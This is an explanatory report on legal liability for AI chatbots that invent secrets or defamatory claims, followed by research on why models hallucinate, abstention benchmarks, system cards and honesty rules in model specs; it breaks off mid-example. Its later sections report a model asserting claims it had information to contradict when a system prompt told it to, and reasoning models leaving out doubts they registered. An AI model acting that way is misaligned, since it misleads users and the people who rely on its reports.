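The effect of a disclaimer also depends on whether users see it and what it tells them. Wolf River alleges that Google's notice appeared only after a user clicked "Show more". The notice described generative AI as experimental and recommended a professional for legal advice, which does little to warn users that a lawsuit might not exist. Adams left the issue for later because she had no evidence of which users had seen which warnings.

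Google made the argument again in *Keene v. Google*. According to Mealey's *Google* (2026), it argued in January that ordinary users would not believe that AI Overviews conveyed facts, because of their disclaimers. The argument is awkward because Google places those summaries above its ordinary search results. The judge found in September that the parties disputed whether a disclaimer had appeared, and let part of the case continue, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026).

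A Munich court rejected the same defence in May 2026. *Google found responsible for AI-generated search results* explains that people who searched for the publisher Verlagshaus24 or its subsidiary GeraMond with the word "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested, got an AI Overview that began by confirming the suspicion. The AI had confused the publishers with other companies suspected of fraud. Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. As Connor reported for the German broadcaster DW, the judges replied that the summary was "a self-contained statement" and gave readers no sign that it was unreliable.

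When a chatbot invents a secret, a disclaimer could help either the claimant or the defendant. Advice to check the answer is useless when only people inside the organisation could confirm it, which helps the claimant. But the defendant could argue that a reasonable reader should ask how a chatbot could know a secret. That argument would be stronger for a general chatbot than for one that a company has connected to its own files, because users have good reason to think the connected chatbot has access to secrets.

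### Fault when nobody wrote the words

Negligence and malice are judgments about people, but no employee of an AI company reads an answer before the user does. Bloomberg Law's *When AI Prompts Are Evidence, Should Old Rules Apply?* (2025) describes such answers as content that "feels authored, although no human wrote it". American courts therefore have to look for fault somewhere other than in the writing or review of the answer.

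A company might be at fault for releasing a model that it knows makes things up. Walters argued that OpenAI was at fault because it knew about hallucinations and still marketed ChatGPT as a research tool. Cason found no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this answer would probably be false. Walters also had not shown what a careful company would have done differently. If releasing the model were enough to establish fault, AI companies would be liable for every false and damaging answer, which is close to liability without fault.

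A company's response to a complaint may also provide evidence of actual malice. Starbuck claims that Google kept publishing falsehoods after its executives and lawyers knew of them. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) suggested that this might be enough for actual malice. Adams accepted it as a possible basis, but Starbuck will have to connect that knowledge to the people at Google responsible for the AI's output.

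A complaint about one answer may not make the company aware of the next one. Starbuck's two letters reached Google's legal department before the first of the 22 statements, so they can only have warned it about earlier statements. Adams did not know what was in the letters. A warning about a claim involving the Capitol riot would be good evidence of fault if the system repeated that claim, but much weaker evidence if it invented a shooting.

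James Keene's case shows how an AI system's claims about a person can change. Keene is an author and former FBI operative whose story became the television series *Black Bird*. He says he first complained in May 2025, after Google's AI described him as serving a life sentence, and that Google privately apologised. The details fit Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer whom Keene befriended in prison for the FBI, so the AI had probably confused the two men. In June 2026, according to the amended complaint, an AI Overview again said Keene was serving a life sentence. By September another was calling him a former drug "kingpin", which exaggerates a real conviction, since Keene did serve time for a drug offence. The judge is treating him as a limited public figure, who must prove actual malice.

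AI companies can stop a system from repeating false claims about a person by blocking the person's name, but this also blocks true statements about that person and about anyone else with the same name. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped mid-response whenever it was about to write certain names, including "Brian Hood". Hood, an Australian mayor, had threatened to sue over a false claim that he had gone to prison for bribery.

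German claimants have avoided much of this problem because a German court can forbid a false statement without finding anyone at fault, although damages normally require fault. In September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court ordered xAI to stop Grok from claiming that Campact, a campaign organisation that relies on donations, received taxpayers' money. Grok had posted the claim from its own account on X, and the court treated xAI as having adopted it. Of these cases, this one comes closest to an invented secret because the claim implied that Campact had concealed where its money came from.

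The Munich court treated the AI Overview as Google's own statement. According to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*, the judges found that the overview had combined material from several sources under headings that none of them contained, and had presented it as an independent answer. A search engine that merely links to a false page is usually responsible for it only after a complaint. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, calls the falsehood ordinary but the liability theory unusual.

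A search on 10 February 2026 still produced a similar answer, after the publishers had sent Google a formal warning. Google could be fined up to €250,000 for each breach of the order, according to PPC Land's *A German judge just made Google responsible for what its AI says*. It also has to pay 80% of the costs. Foo (2026), in *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*, reported in June that Google would appeal. An injunction like this can stop a falsehood within months, but it doesn't compensate a business for the customers it has already lost.

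### Section 230 and generated text

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information provided by someone else. So a person defamed in a Reddit post generally has to sue whoever wrote it rather than Reddit. The protection does not cover content that the service helped to create or develop.

An AI company could argue that its model only rearranges what other people have written. The best precedent for this argument is *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016). Google's ordinary search results had shown Colin O'Kroley's name next to words about indecency with a child, which came from a different case in the same legal document. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected Google because it had only shortened and displayed someone else's text.

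The words in O'Kroley's excerpt all came from the source, even if the excerpt made them misleading, but in Wolf River's case Google's AI wrote a new sentence about a lawsuit that none of its sources reported. It would be hard to find "somebody else" who had provided that information. In the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), the law professors Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer discuss why Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content. Adams's ruling on Starbuck's claim does not settle whether Section 230 applies, because Google did not rely on it in its motion to dismiss. For that motion, Google also accepted that an AI's output can be defamatory.

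Liability is harder to settle when a person planted the false claim. Google's summary repeated a false story about a twerking button that came from Jeffrey Phillips. If he had falsely accused someone of a crime and the summary had quoted him accurately, Google would have had a much better argument under Section 230. The victim might then have been left with a claim against Phillips, who had far less money than Google. A summary that dropped his name and stated the story as fact would fall somewhere between accurate quotation and invention by the AI.

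### Chatbots that speak for a company

Sometimes a chatbot makes a false statement about its own company and a customer loses money. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about fares for bereaved passengers. It said he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days, but Air Canada's policy did not allow claims after travel. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia awarded him C$650.88 in damages, or just over C$812 with interest and fees.

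Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, which made the airline responsible for the information it gave customers. Air Canada also pointed out that the correct policy was on another page, but the tribunal saw no reason why Moffatt should have known that one part of the site was more accurate than another. It held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information to someone who reasonably relies on it.

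The same reasoning could apply if a retailer's chatbot invented an unannounced discount and a customer bought something because of it. The customer would not have to prove damage to anyone's reputation. But the decision does not bind other courts, and it concerned a service that the airline was supposed to describe accurately.

The Hangzhou Internet Court reached the opposite result in a case about a general chatbot. In June 2025, a user named Liang asked it about a university's campuses and received false information. When he objected, the chatbot insisted that it was right, promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and suggested that he sue in Hangzhou. He did, seeking 9,999 yuan from the company that ran the chatbot.

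The court held that an AI is not a legal person and cannot make a promise of its own, and that the company had not authorised the chatbot to make one on its behalf. The court also treated the chatbot as a service rather than a product, so Liang had to prove fault, and he failed. It awarded him nothing, finding that the company had warned users about errors and taken ordinary technical measures to reduce them, and that he had shown no actual loss.

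Both decisions deny that the chatbot is a person. They differ mainly in what each company set up its chatbot to do. Air Canada offered its chatbot as a source of information about its own services, whereas the Chinese company had not set up its chatbot to settle compensation claims. A user who gets an invented company secret from a general chatbot is closer to Liang's position, at least if the only complaint is that the chatbot promised something untrue. A person who became ill after such a conversation would bring a different claim, based on the harm.

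### Accuracy rules in Europe

People in Europe can also complain that a chatbot's output breaks data-protection law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and gives people the right to have errors corrected. The person complaining does not need to prove that anyone believed the falsehood or that it cost them money.

In March 2025 the privacy group noyb used this rule on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no criminal record. ChatGPT had told him that he was a convicted murderer who had killed two of his sons. The false story included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children. noyb asked the Norwegian regulator to fine OpenAI and order it to delete the output and adjust its model.

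Correcting a model is harder than correcting a database entry, because a false sentence may not be stored anywhere. Hamburg's data-protection authority argued in 2024 that language models do not store personal data as such, though it accepted that their output can contain it. Disclaimers are a weaker defence under data-protection law than in *Walters*. A taskforce of European regulators concluded in 2024 that warnings about ChatGPT's errors help users but are not enough to satisfy the accuracy rule.

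The GDPR protects people, not companies, so neither Wolf River nor iFlytek could rely on it. Consumer law is broader because it requires that users receive fair warning, whoever the false answer is about. Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, investigated whether DeepSeek had warned users clearly enough that its chatbot could invent things. It closed the case in January 2026 without finding that DeepSeek had broken the law, after the company made binding commitments that included clearer warnings in Italian and work to reduce the errors. The commitments may make future users more careful, but they provide no remedy for a company that the chatbot has invented secrets about.

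### Whether a false secret can be a trade secret

A company usually cannot claim trade secret theft over information that an AI system made up. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive and the US Defend Trade Secrets Act protect information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. If a system invents a launch date for a company that has not chosen one, the company has no secret date that could have been stolen.

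The result may be the same if the chatbot guesses correctly. Both laws allow people to work out a secret independently, so the company would have to show that the date came from its own files or from someone who had a duty to keep it confidential. Outsiders faced the same problem with Amazon Q. Suing would also be unattractive because the company would have to confirm that the date was right.

Privacy law offers people more protection from false secrets. In *McKennitt v Ash* (2006), the English Court of Appeal held that a claim for misuse of private information depends on whether the information is private, not whether it is true. Claimants therefore do not have to say which parts of an intimate story are accurate. A person might be able to rely on this rule if a chatbot invented their medical history.

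### Whether a false tip can be inside information

A trader who buys shares because a chatbot has invented a takeover bid is probably not committing insider dealing. Under the Market Abuse Regulation, inside information must be precise and must concern circumstances or events that are real or may reasonably be expected. A bid that nobody has planned is neither. Market manipulation rules are a better fit for anyone who spreads the tip.

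English law can punish an attempted crime even when the facts make the crime impossible, as when a smuggler carries harmless powder believing it is heroin. A trader who buys shares because of a forged memo, believing it came from a company's director, could in principle be guilty of attempted insider dealing. It would be much harder to show that someone who relied on a public chatbot believed they had an inside source.

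Advance knowledge that a rumour will be published can also be inside information, even if the rumour is false. In *Mr A v Autorité des marchés financiers* (2022), a journalist had told contacts that he was about to publish articles about rumoured takeover bids. The EU's Court of Justice held that advance knowledge of such an article can be precise enough to be inside information. Someone who learns that a newspaper is about to print a fabricated leak, and trades before it appears, could therefore be dealing on inside information about the newspaper's plans.

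People who lose money on a false tip may be able to sue, even if they thought they were cheating. In *Bateman Eichler v. Berner* (1985), investors said that a broker and a company's president had given them false inside information about a gold discovery in Surinam. The US Supreme Court held that the investors' willingness to trade on a secret did not automatically prevent them from suing. The ruling helps victims of a forger, but a person misled by a chatbot would still have to show that someone had meant to deceive them or had been seriously reckless.

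### Pretending to reveal an official secret

British law punishes some disclosures of false secrets as though the secrets were true. Section 1 of the Official Secrets Act 1989 makes it a crime for certain people to disclose information about security or intelligence without permission. Under section 1(2), this includes "making any statement which purports to be a disclosure of such information", or making a statement that the speaker intends the audience to take as a disclosure. A former MI5 officer who published an invented account of a secret operation could therefore go to prison for up to two years.

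This rule helps the government because prosecutors do not have to tell the court which parts of the officer's story were true, so a trial need not confirm the secrets it is meant to protect. The rule also reflects the damage a former officer can do, since the public has good reason to believe what they say.

Section 1(2) applies only to current and former members of the security and intelligence services and to people a minister has formally notified that they are covered. Other civil servants and government contractors fall under a separate offence in section 1(3), which requires a damaging disclosure and has no equivalent rule about pretended disclosures. Journalists can commit an offence under section 5 by publishing protected information that an official has leaked, but information invented by a chatbot did not come from an official.

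Section 1(2) therefore does not cover an AI company whose chatbot makes up an MI5 programme, or a member of the public who posts the answer. But a notified official who used a chatbot to write the same story and published it as a disclosure could be prosecuted. Forgers who work for a foreign state fall under the National Security Act 2023, which makes it an offence to interfere in British public life, and this can include making a misrepresentation. That offence would cover an operation like Dark Clark if it were aimed at Britain, though its operators would have to come within reach of a British court to be tried.

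## Why models guess at secrets, and how often they decline

Mark Walters lost his case against OpenAI partly because he had not shown what a more careful company would have done. In September 2025, four months after that ruling, three OpenAI researchers and a colleague at Georgia Tech published *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), which suggests one answer. They argue that models make things up because developers train and test them in ways that reward guessing. If they are right, a developer could reduce how many secrets its models invent by changing how it scores answers.

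### How the guessing starts

During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the text in a very large collection of documents. Kalai and colleagues prove that this stage leads to some false statements even if every document is accurate. Their proof connects writing true statements with the simpler task of recognising them. If the model were given a quiz in which half the statements were true and half were plausible errors, the share of false statements in its own writing would be at least roughly twice the share of the quiz it got wrong.

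Models rarely misspell words, because spelling follows patterns that recur throughout their training documents. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training documents appear just once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A secret launch date appears in none of the documents, so a model cannot memorise it.

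A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would be very bad at predicting documents, because most of them say something else. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew, but it still guessed. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

### When a guess pays

Developers then train the model further to make it a useful assistant, which removes many errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that test scoring limits this improvement. Most benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models, give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can gain a point but never lose one. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and the tenth gave only partial credit.

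They propose telling the model, as part of each question, how confident it needs to be before it answers. If that threshold is *t*, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. For a model whose chance of being right is *p*:

expected score from answering = *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Answering beats declining only if this is above zero. Multiplying through by (1 − *t*) gives *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*. The −*pt* on both sides cancels, leaving *p* > *t*. A model therefore scores best by answering only when its confidence exceeds the threshold.

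Suppose a user asks which month an unannounced phone will launch, and the model considers each of the next 20 months equally likely. Its confidence in any one month is 0.05.

| Threshold *t* | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary benchmark) | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −8.50 |

The paper gives the penalty at 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3. Even a guess that is wrong 19 times out of 20 is the best choice on an ordinary benchmark, but it becomes a bad choice once errors carry a serious penalty.

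Kalai and colleagues identify an incentive to guess, but they do not measure how much of the guessing it causes. Developers can also penalise wrong answers in their own training, even if public benchmarks do not. Real users don't state how confident a model should be before it answers. Someone choosing a phone can tolerate more error than someone about to sell shares, and both might type the same question. Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty would reflect the likely harm, but consider this impractical because the harm varies with the problem and the user.

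The incentive to guess is probably stronger for secrets. A benchmark normally needs an answer key, and no outsider can write one for a date that a company hasn't announced. Benchmarks are therefore likely to include few questions about secrets, so a model will seldom lose points for guessing at them.

### Why a familiar name may set off an invention

Scoring doesn't explain why the same model will guess about one subject and decline to answer about another, but Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a mechanism that might. The researchers examined Claude 3.5 Haiku for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, and found that the model replies by default that it has too little information. When a question mentions someone the model knows well, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, a "known entity"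 feature suppresses this default and the model answers. The default stayed active when they asked about "Michael Batkin", a name the model did not recognise.

The researchers then switched on the "known answer" features directly, and the model said quite consistently that Batkin plays chess. This is better evidence than a correlation, because changing the features produced the invented answer.

The same error can happen without interference when the model recognises a name but lacks the fact the user wants. The model named a famous paper when asked for one by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, but he did not write it. When asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, it replied that it could not confidently name one. The "known" features were weakly active for Karpathy, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model also declined to name a paper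 by him. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) had already found similar signals for athletes and films that could be used to make a model refuse to answer.

Well-known companies and government agencies may be especially likely subjects for invented secrets, though this is an inference that none of these experiments tested. Nvidia's name appears in an enormous number of documents, so it should strongly activate the features for known entities. If those features respond mainly to the name, a question about an unannounced Nvidia card could suppress the default reply just as a question about a card already on sale would. A question about a start-up that nobody has written about would be more likely to get "I don't know".

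Some known cases fit this inference. Bard made up specifications for Nvidia and AMD, and Ani invented a meeting at xAI. But people ask about famous organisations more often, and reporters are more likely to write about the results, so such cases would be common even if the inference were wrong. A fairer test would ask a model the same questions about unreleased products from famous and obscure companies. The description of the mechanism is also incomplete, since Anthropic says its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts. Newer models may have learned to recognise questions about unreleased products as a separate category.

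### How often models decline, and what reasoning training does

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 questions with no definite answer. Some of these rest on a false premise, leave out a necessary detail or concern events after the model's training. Others have no agreed answer, depend on opinion or don't make clear what the user wants. The main measure was how often a model abstained when it should have. Another model marked the responses and agreed with human markers on 88% of a sample.

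Across versions of Meta's Llama models with between 8 billion and 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), how often they declined to answer barely changed on average. The models did well on questions that nobody can answer and struggled with the other kinds. A question about an unannounced launch date resembles both, because the public has no answer to it, but a model may treat it as an ordinary product question that is missing a detail.

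Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two reasoning models, which are trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer, with the ordinary models they were made from. More surprisingly, reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average, and did so even in mathematics and science, the subjects it was meant to improve. When the researchers removed essential information from mathematical problems, the reasoning models often made it up. Raising one model's reasoning limit from 512 tokens to as many as 4,096 improved its accuracy but left its abstention unchanged or worse.

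The reasoning often contained doubts that the final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports a similar gap in reasoning models, which registered internally that a problem had no solution but still failed to state this. For someone who asks about a secret, this would mean that the answer omitted a warning that was available to the model.

AbstentionBench also offers some experimental support for the argument about scoring. The developers of Tülu 3, an openly documented family of models, released a copy after each stage of its later training. Abstention generally improved through the first two stages, which used example answers and then human-style preferences. It fell after the third, which rewarded answers that a program could verify as correct. This closely resembles the right-or-wrong scoring that Kalai and colleagues criticise, but the third stage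 used mathematics and tests of following instructions, so the result is only indirect evidence of how such training affects answers to questions about companies. A system prompt that described when to abstain made both ordinary and reasoning models decline more often, with little increase in how often they declined questions they could have answered.

### Invented names and published facts

Some tests ask about things that do not exist, so any description must be invented. *HalluLens* (2025) does this in two ways. The first asks a model to describe made-up animals, plants and medicines with realistic names, such as "Penapis lusitanica". The second asks it to explain businesses, events and products invented by language models. The score is the share of these non-existent things that the model accepts as real.

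HalluLens asks about invented businesses and products, which brings it close to fabricated leaks, but it may be too easy a test. Made-up companies have unfamiliar names, and Claude 3.5 Haiku kept to its default reply when a name was unfamiliar. A question about Apple's next phone combines a very familiar name with a missing fact. If the inference about famous names is right, a model could do well on HalluLens and still invent Apple's launch dates.

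In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) instead tested models on real but difficult facts. They wrote 6,000 questions from authoritative publications on 42 topics, including business, law and medicine. The models had no search tools and were told to answer only if confident, because declining was better than being wrong.

The main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. A wrong answer therefore lowers the score as much as a right one raises it, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.5 in Kalai's formula. A separate hallucination rate measures how often, among the questions a model did not get right, it answered wrongly instead of declining or giving a partly correct answer.

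When the benchmark launched in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, the score a program would get by declining every question. By late 2026 the results were far better, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 revision that removed the questions most models had mastered. In the table, figures marked "about" are calculated from the other two in the same row.

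| Model | Edition | Correct | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 2025 | 16% | 26% | about −6 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 2025 | 39% | 81% | about −10 |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 39% | 64% | about 0 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 2025 | 36% | about 49% | 4.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 2026 | 79% | about 57% | 67 |

Fable 5.2 had the highest net score of any model, mainly because it got so many answers right. On the 21% of questions that it did not get right, it gave a wrong answer 57% of the time, though rounding in the published scores could move that figure by about six points either way. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 had the lowest hallucination rates, at 4% each, followed by a much smaller model, LFM3-1.7B, at 8%.

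The hallucination rate is the more relevant number for questions about secrets. Knowing published facts doesn't help a model with unpublished ones, so all that matters is how it responds when it lacks the answer. The small model's result suggests that a developer can teach a model to decline without first teaching it many facts, although a low rate can also come from declining too often. If these rates carried over exactly, 100 people asking for a secret launch date would get about four invented dates from either version of Gemini 4 and 57 from Fable 5.2.

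The AA-Omniscience results probably don't carry over exactly to questions about secrets. Every question in the benchmark has a published answer, so many of the errors may come from facts the model half remembers. A model is unlikely to have even a partial memory of a secret, and the word "unannounced" in a question hints that no outsider has the answer, which may lead the model to decline more often. However, a familiar name in the question could make it more likely to guess.

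The newer results also suggest that reasoning doesn't have to make models guess more. At its three highest effort settings, Fable 5.2 got 77%, 78% and 79% of the answers right, and its share of wrong answers stayed at 12% or 13%. Kirichenko and colleagues may have found a fault in how developers trained reasoning models in early 2025, one that later training could correct.

None of these benchmarks directly tests models on non-public information about real organisations. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* comes closer, because some of its unknowable questions concern things that exist now but are hidden. A dedicated test would not be hard to build. Its designers could ask for unannounced dates and count every firm answer as a failure, even one that later proved correct. They would not need to know any secrets, only to check that nobody had published the dates before the model's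 training ended.

### What recent system cards add

Developers publish some of their own measurements in system cards, the technical reports that accompany new models. In its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic described hallucination as "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6. But in September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 when answering factual questions without looking anything up. Mythos 5.1 gave more correct and more incorrect answers, and its net score was slightly lower.

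The greater willingness to answer did users little harm on questions about published facts, because the extra correct answers nearly made up for the extra errors. But when models answer more questions about secrets, almost all the extra answers are wrong. A developer who looked only at the net score could miss this.

Some cards also separate mistakes about the world from mistakes about the material given to the model. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, calls these factual hallucinations and input hallucinations. It reports that the model did better than any earlier Claude on nearly every measure of honesty. Input hallucinations matter most for assistants that companies connect to their own files, such as the one in Knostic's mock company that made up an employee's personal details. A model that recalls published facts almost perfectly could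 still invent details like these.

A model can also give a false answer when it has information that contradicts it. According to the same September card, Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. When it judged the harm to be low, it more often followed system prompts that told it to assert things it had information to contradict. A chatbot's confident statement about an unreleased product could therefore come from its operator's instructions, in which case better training in abstention would not prevent it.

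### What web search changes

Most of the figures above describe models without a search tool, but many chatbots can now look things up. Search helps most by showing that a company has announced nothing. If Apple had given a launch date, hundreds of news sites would have reported it, so a competent search that finds no such report is strong evidence that the date isn't public, and the chatbot can tell the user so. For a small company that few reporters follow, the same empty result is weaker evidence. Either way, the search can't show whether the company has privately chosen a date.

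The model also has to run the search. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model with a poor sense of its own knowledge may ignore its tools when it needs them. If a familiar company name makes a model more likely to answer, it may also make the model less likely to search first, though nobody seems to have tested this.

Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which search reduced hallucinations, but they argue that search does not remove the incentive to guess. When a search fails to answer the question, a model that earns points only for correct answers still scores best by guessing.

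Searches about secrets also tend to return rumours, fan sites and articles that repeat one another. Some of this material may have been planted, as Jeffrey Phillips' posts about the twerking button were and as the posts about DeepSeek's shareholders may have been. Such results can mislead even a model that follows the threshold rule perfectly. Suppose a model starts with a confidence of 0.05 that a phone will launch in March. It finds six posts that all give March as the launch month, treats them as independent reports and raises its confidence to 0.80. With a threshold of 0.75, it should now answer, because its expected score is 0.80 − 0.20 × 3 = 0.20.

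If all six posts copy one person's invention, the real chance of a March launch is still 0.05, and the expected score is still −2.80. The rule protects users only if the model is well calibrated, meaning its confidence matches how often it is right. The model in this example would have had good reason to decline without search, but with search it gives the planted date and can cite six sources for it.

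## How a model should answer a question about a secret

A chatbot that finds six forum posts giving March as a phone's launch month can reply that the posts exist, that none of them identifies a source, and that the manufacturer has announced nothing. This avoids both refusing to answer and simply repeating the date, and the reply is true whether or not the phone comes out in March.

### Five kinds of question

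The question "When does it launch?" could be about a date that the product's manufacturer announced last week, one it has chosen but kept private, or one that nobody has chosen yet. An honest answer depends on which of these is true and on what the model can look up.

| What the user asks about | Example | What an honest answer contains |
|---|---|---|
| A public fact outside the model's reach | A phone announced after the model's training data ended, when the model has no search tool | The date its training data ends, and where the user can look |
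| A fact that a search could find | The same phone, when the model has a search tool | What the search found, with the source and its date |
| A non-public fact | A launch date that the manufacturer has chosen but not announced | That the model has no access to the company's plans, plus any useful public evidence |
| Something that does not exist | The launch date of a phone that nobody has planned | The same, unless public evidence shows that the thing does not exist |
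| Confidential material that the model holds | Its system prompt, or a file that its operator has marked private | A refusal to reveal the material, without a false denial |

A model often can't tell whether something is still secret. Without a search tool, it cannot distinguish a phone announced last week from one that is still secret, so even "the company hasn't announced it" is a guess. It can only report that its training data includes no announcement and ends on a certain date.

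A search can settle that question, but not whether a secret date exists. "I don't know the launch date" suggests that there is one. "I don't know whether the company has set a date" avoids this. A model can be firmer about things that would normally leave a public record. If it had searched Minnesota court records for a lawsuit by the state against Wolf River Electric and found nothing, it could have said there was probably no such lawsuit.

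Models can also be wrong about what their training data contains. Claude Opus 4.5 had memorized a long internal Anthropic document, which users recovered before the company published it. A model should therefore not claim that its training data contains no secrets. When a user asks about a launch date, it is safer for the model to say "I have no access to the company's internal plans."

### What developers ask for

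OpenAI's public Model Spec sets out how the company's models should behave. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, which it introduced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about.

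The revision also added rules on memory and context. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a model should separate what a user told it from what it inferred, and should not claim to have stored, deleted or forgotten something unless it knows that it has. This rule covers users' own data, but the reasoning applies equally to the case of Allan Brooks, whom ChatGPT falsely assured that it had marked their conversation for human review.

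In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new version of the spec with the old one and found them similar in philosophy and practice. The new version sorts risks into manipulation by third parties, failures that originate with the model, and harmful instructions from users or developers. These categories correspond roughly to planted claims, model fabrications and forged leaks. Mowshowitz's main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases.

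The October 2025 edition (OpenAI, 2025) includes an example in which the system prompt forbids the word "delve" and a user asks whether the instructions include that word. "Yes" would reveal a confidential instruction and "No" would be a lie, so the model should answer that it can't help with that. OpenAI allowed lying only as a last resort, for instance when a user has designed a trick question so that even a refusal would reveal the secret. A model could still share facts that affect the user. For example, a shop's chatbot might keep its instructions private but explain that only store staff can approve refunds.

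Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, covers many of the same topics. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's reliance on rules, and thinks the 2026 revision widened the difference.

| Subject | OpenAI, October 2025 | Anthropic, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Be open about knowledge and confidence, and make uncertainty clear where needed | Express no more and no less confidence than the evidence supports |
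| Confidential instructions | Refuse without confirming or denying, and lie only as a last resort | Claude may decline to reveal them but may not lie about them |
| Fiction | The model may invent facts when a user asks for them | Honesty rules cover sincere claims, so requested fiction and role-play are not lies |
| Playing another character | A developer may have the model deny knowing which model it is | Claude may use another name and decline to identify itself, but may not deny being Claude |

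The last row affects whether users can believe a model that says it doesn't know a secret. In OpenAI's example, a developer has built a bot called Fred on GPT-4 and wants to hide this. When a user asks, Fred may answer, "I'm not sure, I'm just a bot named Fred." Developers can have ordinary commercial reasons for hiding a supplier, though OpenAI notes that using its models to mislead people may still break its usage policies. But if a model sometimes pretends not to know things, its "I don't know" becomes less believable when it is true. Anthropic's rule avoids this problem but gives developers less control.

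xAI has published some of Grok's system prompts. One instruction from 2025 dealt directly with invented company information. If users asked what a subscription cost, Grok was to send them to the company's website and not make anything up.

### Why "I can't share that" misleads

"I can't share that" is an honest reply only if the chatbot has information to withhold. If it has none, the reply falsely suggests that a secret exists and that the chatbot has access to it. A user who asked about a possible merger might take the reply as confirmation and buy shares.

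The refusal in the "delve" example works only if the model gives the same answer about other words. If it answers "No" when asked about "banana" and refuses when asked about "delve", the user can infer the instruction. Government agencies that neither confirm nor deny have the same problem. The ambiguity is justified when the model has instructions to protect. A general chatbot has no information about a stranger's merger plans, so a vague refusal misleads the user without protecting anything.

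Even a carefully written answer can be misread. The 2025 Spec includes an example in which a distressed user believes that television newscasters are reading their thoughts and asks why they have been targeted. The recommended reply is sympathetic and suggests talking to a clinician, but it includes the words "I can't tell you why the newscasters would be singling you out". A frightened reader could take this to mean that there is a reason and the chatbot is hiding it. Adam Hourican, who already believed that xAI was watching him, might have read it that way. "I've seen no sign that they are" would be harder to misread.

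A manufacturer's own support chatbot is in a different position because its files might contain the launch plans. It can answer, "We don't discuss products we haven't announced." That is true whether or not a new phone exists, and it reveals nothing as long as the chatbot gives the same answer every time.

### Three questions, answered badly and well

Suppose a user asks a chatbot with a search tool when a manufacturer's next phone will come out and what it will cost. A poor answer gives 14 September, $849 and a codename, and credits "supply-chain sources". The source is as invented as the date, and the codename makes the answer look like inside knowledge. A better answer would be:

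> I can't find any announcement of this phone, and I have no access to the company's plans. The company launched eight of its last ten flagship phones in September, so September is the most likely month if a new one comes out this year. The current model costs $799.

The better answer gives a real price that the user can check and leaves the user to judge whether the next phone will cost more. It could also attach a probability to September. One simple method, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one to the number of successes and two to the number of trials:

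(8 + 1) ÷ (10 + 2) = 0.75

So the chance of a September launch is about 75% if the company launches a phone this year and this year is like the previous ten. A parts shortage or a change of strategy would make the estimate less reliable.

Next, suppose that a user asks for the top speed of Aurora, a spy plane that aviation enthusiasts have discussed since the 1980s. A poor answer states that it flies at six times the speed of sound from a base in Nevada. "I'm not allowed to discuss classified programmes" is also poor, because it suggests that the programme is real. So is "Aurora does not exist", which an outsider can't know. A better answer would be:

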